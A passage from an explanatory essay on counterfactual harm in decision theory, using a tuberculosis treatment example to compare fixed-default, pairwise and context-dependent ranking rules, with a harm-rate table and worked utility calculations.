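A defender of counterfactual harm can answer the circle more directly by keeping the default fixed. The doctor in the example changes it after each decision, first measuring harm against no treatment and then against strong antibiotics. Richens and colleagues use the same default while the agent compares its options, so each treatment has one harm rate and ranking the treatments by that rate can't produce a circle. The table gives the harm rates under the same-rank coupling.

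| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Every row contains a consistent ranking. The circle appears only when the doctor reads one comparison from each row.

This reply removes the inconsistency, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on the default. Whichever treatment is the default ranks first, because a treatment can't harm people relative to itself. In medicine, the default also tends to change. Sawant and Stensrud measure harm against the existing standard of care, which a successful trial can change. A hospital that kept "no treatment" as its default for decades would be comparing new drugs with an option its doctors no longer chose.

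An agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility can update its default without cycling between treatments. It leaves the default only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm, so every change raises expected utility and the agent can't return to an earlier treatment. In the tuberculosis example, all three treatments have the same expected utility, so an agent with any λ above zero keeps its default.

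Such an agent's final choice can still depend on its starting point. On the cure scale, with the same-rank coupling and λ = 2, we calculate that each change that raises the average has an expected harm of 0.67, so the agent requires a gain of more than 1.33. It switches an untreated patient to strong antibiotics because the gain is 1.83. It keeps a patient with the same prospects on weak antibiotics if they started on them, because switching to strong ones gains only 1.

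### Comparing in pairs or against the whole list

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki discuss the tuberculosis example in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* and distinguish two ways to choose between treatments when counterfactual outcomes matter. Under a menu-dependent rule, the doctor compares each treatment only with the others available at the time. Sawant and Stensrud's three separate comparisons follow such a rule, and its choices can form a cycle. Under a context-dependent rule, the doctor fixes a full list of treatments in advance and scores each one, and the score may depend on the outcomes of that treatment and of all the others on the list. These scores stay the same even when only two treatments are available, so the choices are always consistent.

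Scoring each treatment against a fixed default is a simple context-dependent rule. Each treatment's score depends on its own outcomes and the default's, and the default remains the point of comparison even if the doctor can no longer choose it.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki restate a theorem from research on regret about rules that compare options in pairs and treat both alike, with neither as the default. If such a rule never produces a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, whatever the options and however their outcomes are coupled, it must choose as an ordinary utility function would. A doctor who compares treatments in pairs, with no default, must therefore either ignore counterfactuals or accept that some set of treatments will produce a cycle.

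They also argue that the circle isn't really inconsistent. Choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment is a different prospect from choosing them over weak antibiotics, just as surviving one gun can be a different outcome depending on what the other gun would have done. When the prospects are described this fully, their ranking contains no circle. This answers the charge that the doctor is irrational, but it doesn't help a patient who has to take one of the three treatments. They too regard a context-dependent rule as the natural approach to that decision.

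Such a rule can make the choice between two treatments depend on a third. Suppose the doctor scores each treatment by the average number of others on the list that it would beat for a given patient, and assumes that a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent. We calculate scores of 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak ones, so the doctor prefers no treatment to strong antibiotics. If weak antibiotics were not on the list, the doctor would prefer strong antibiotics, because they beat no treatment for 7/12 of patients. The doctor would therefore have to decide whether to list a drug that the hospital doesn't stock.
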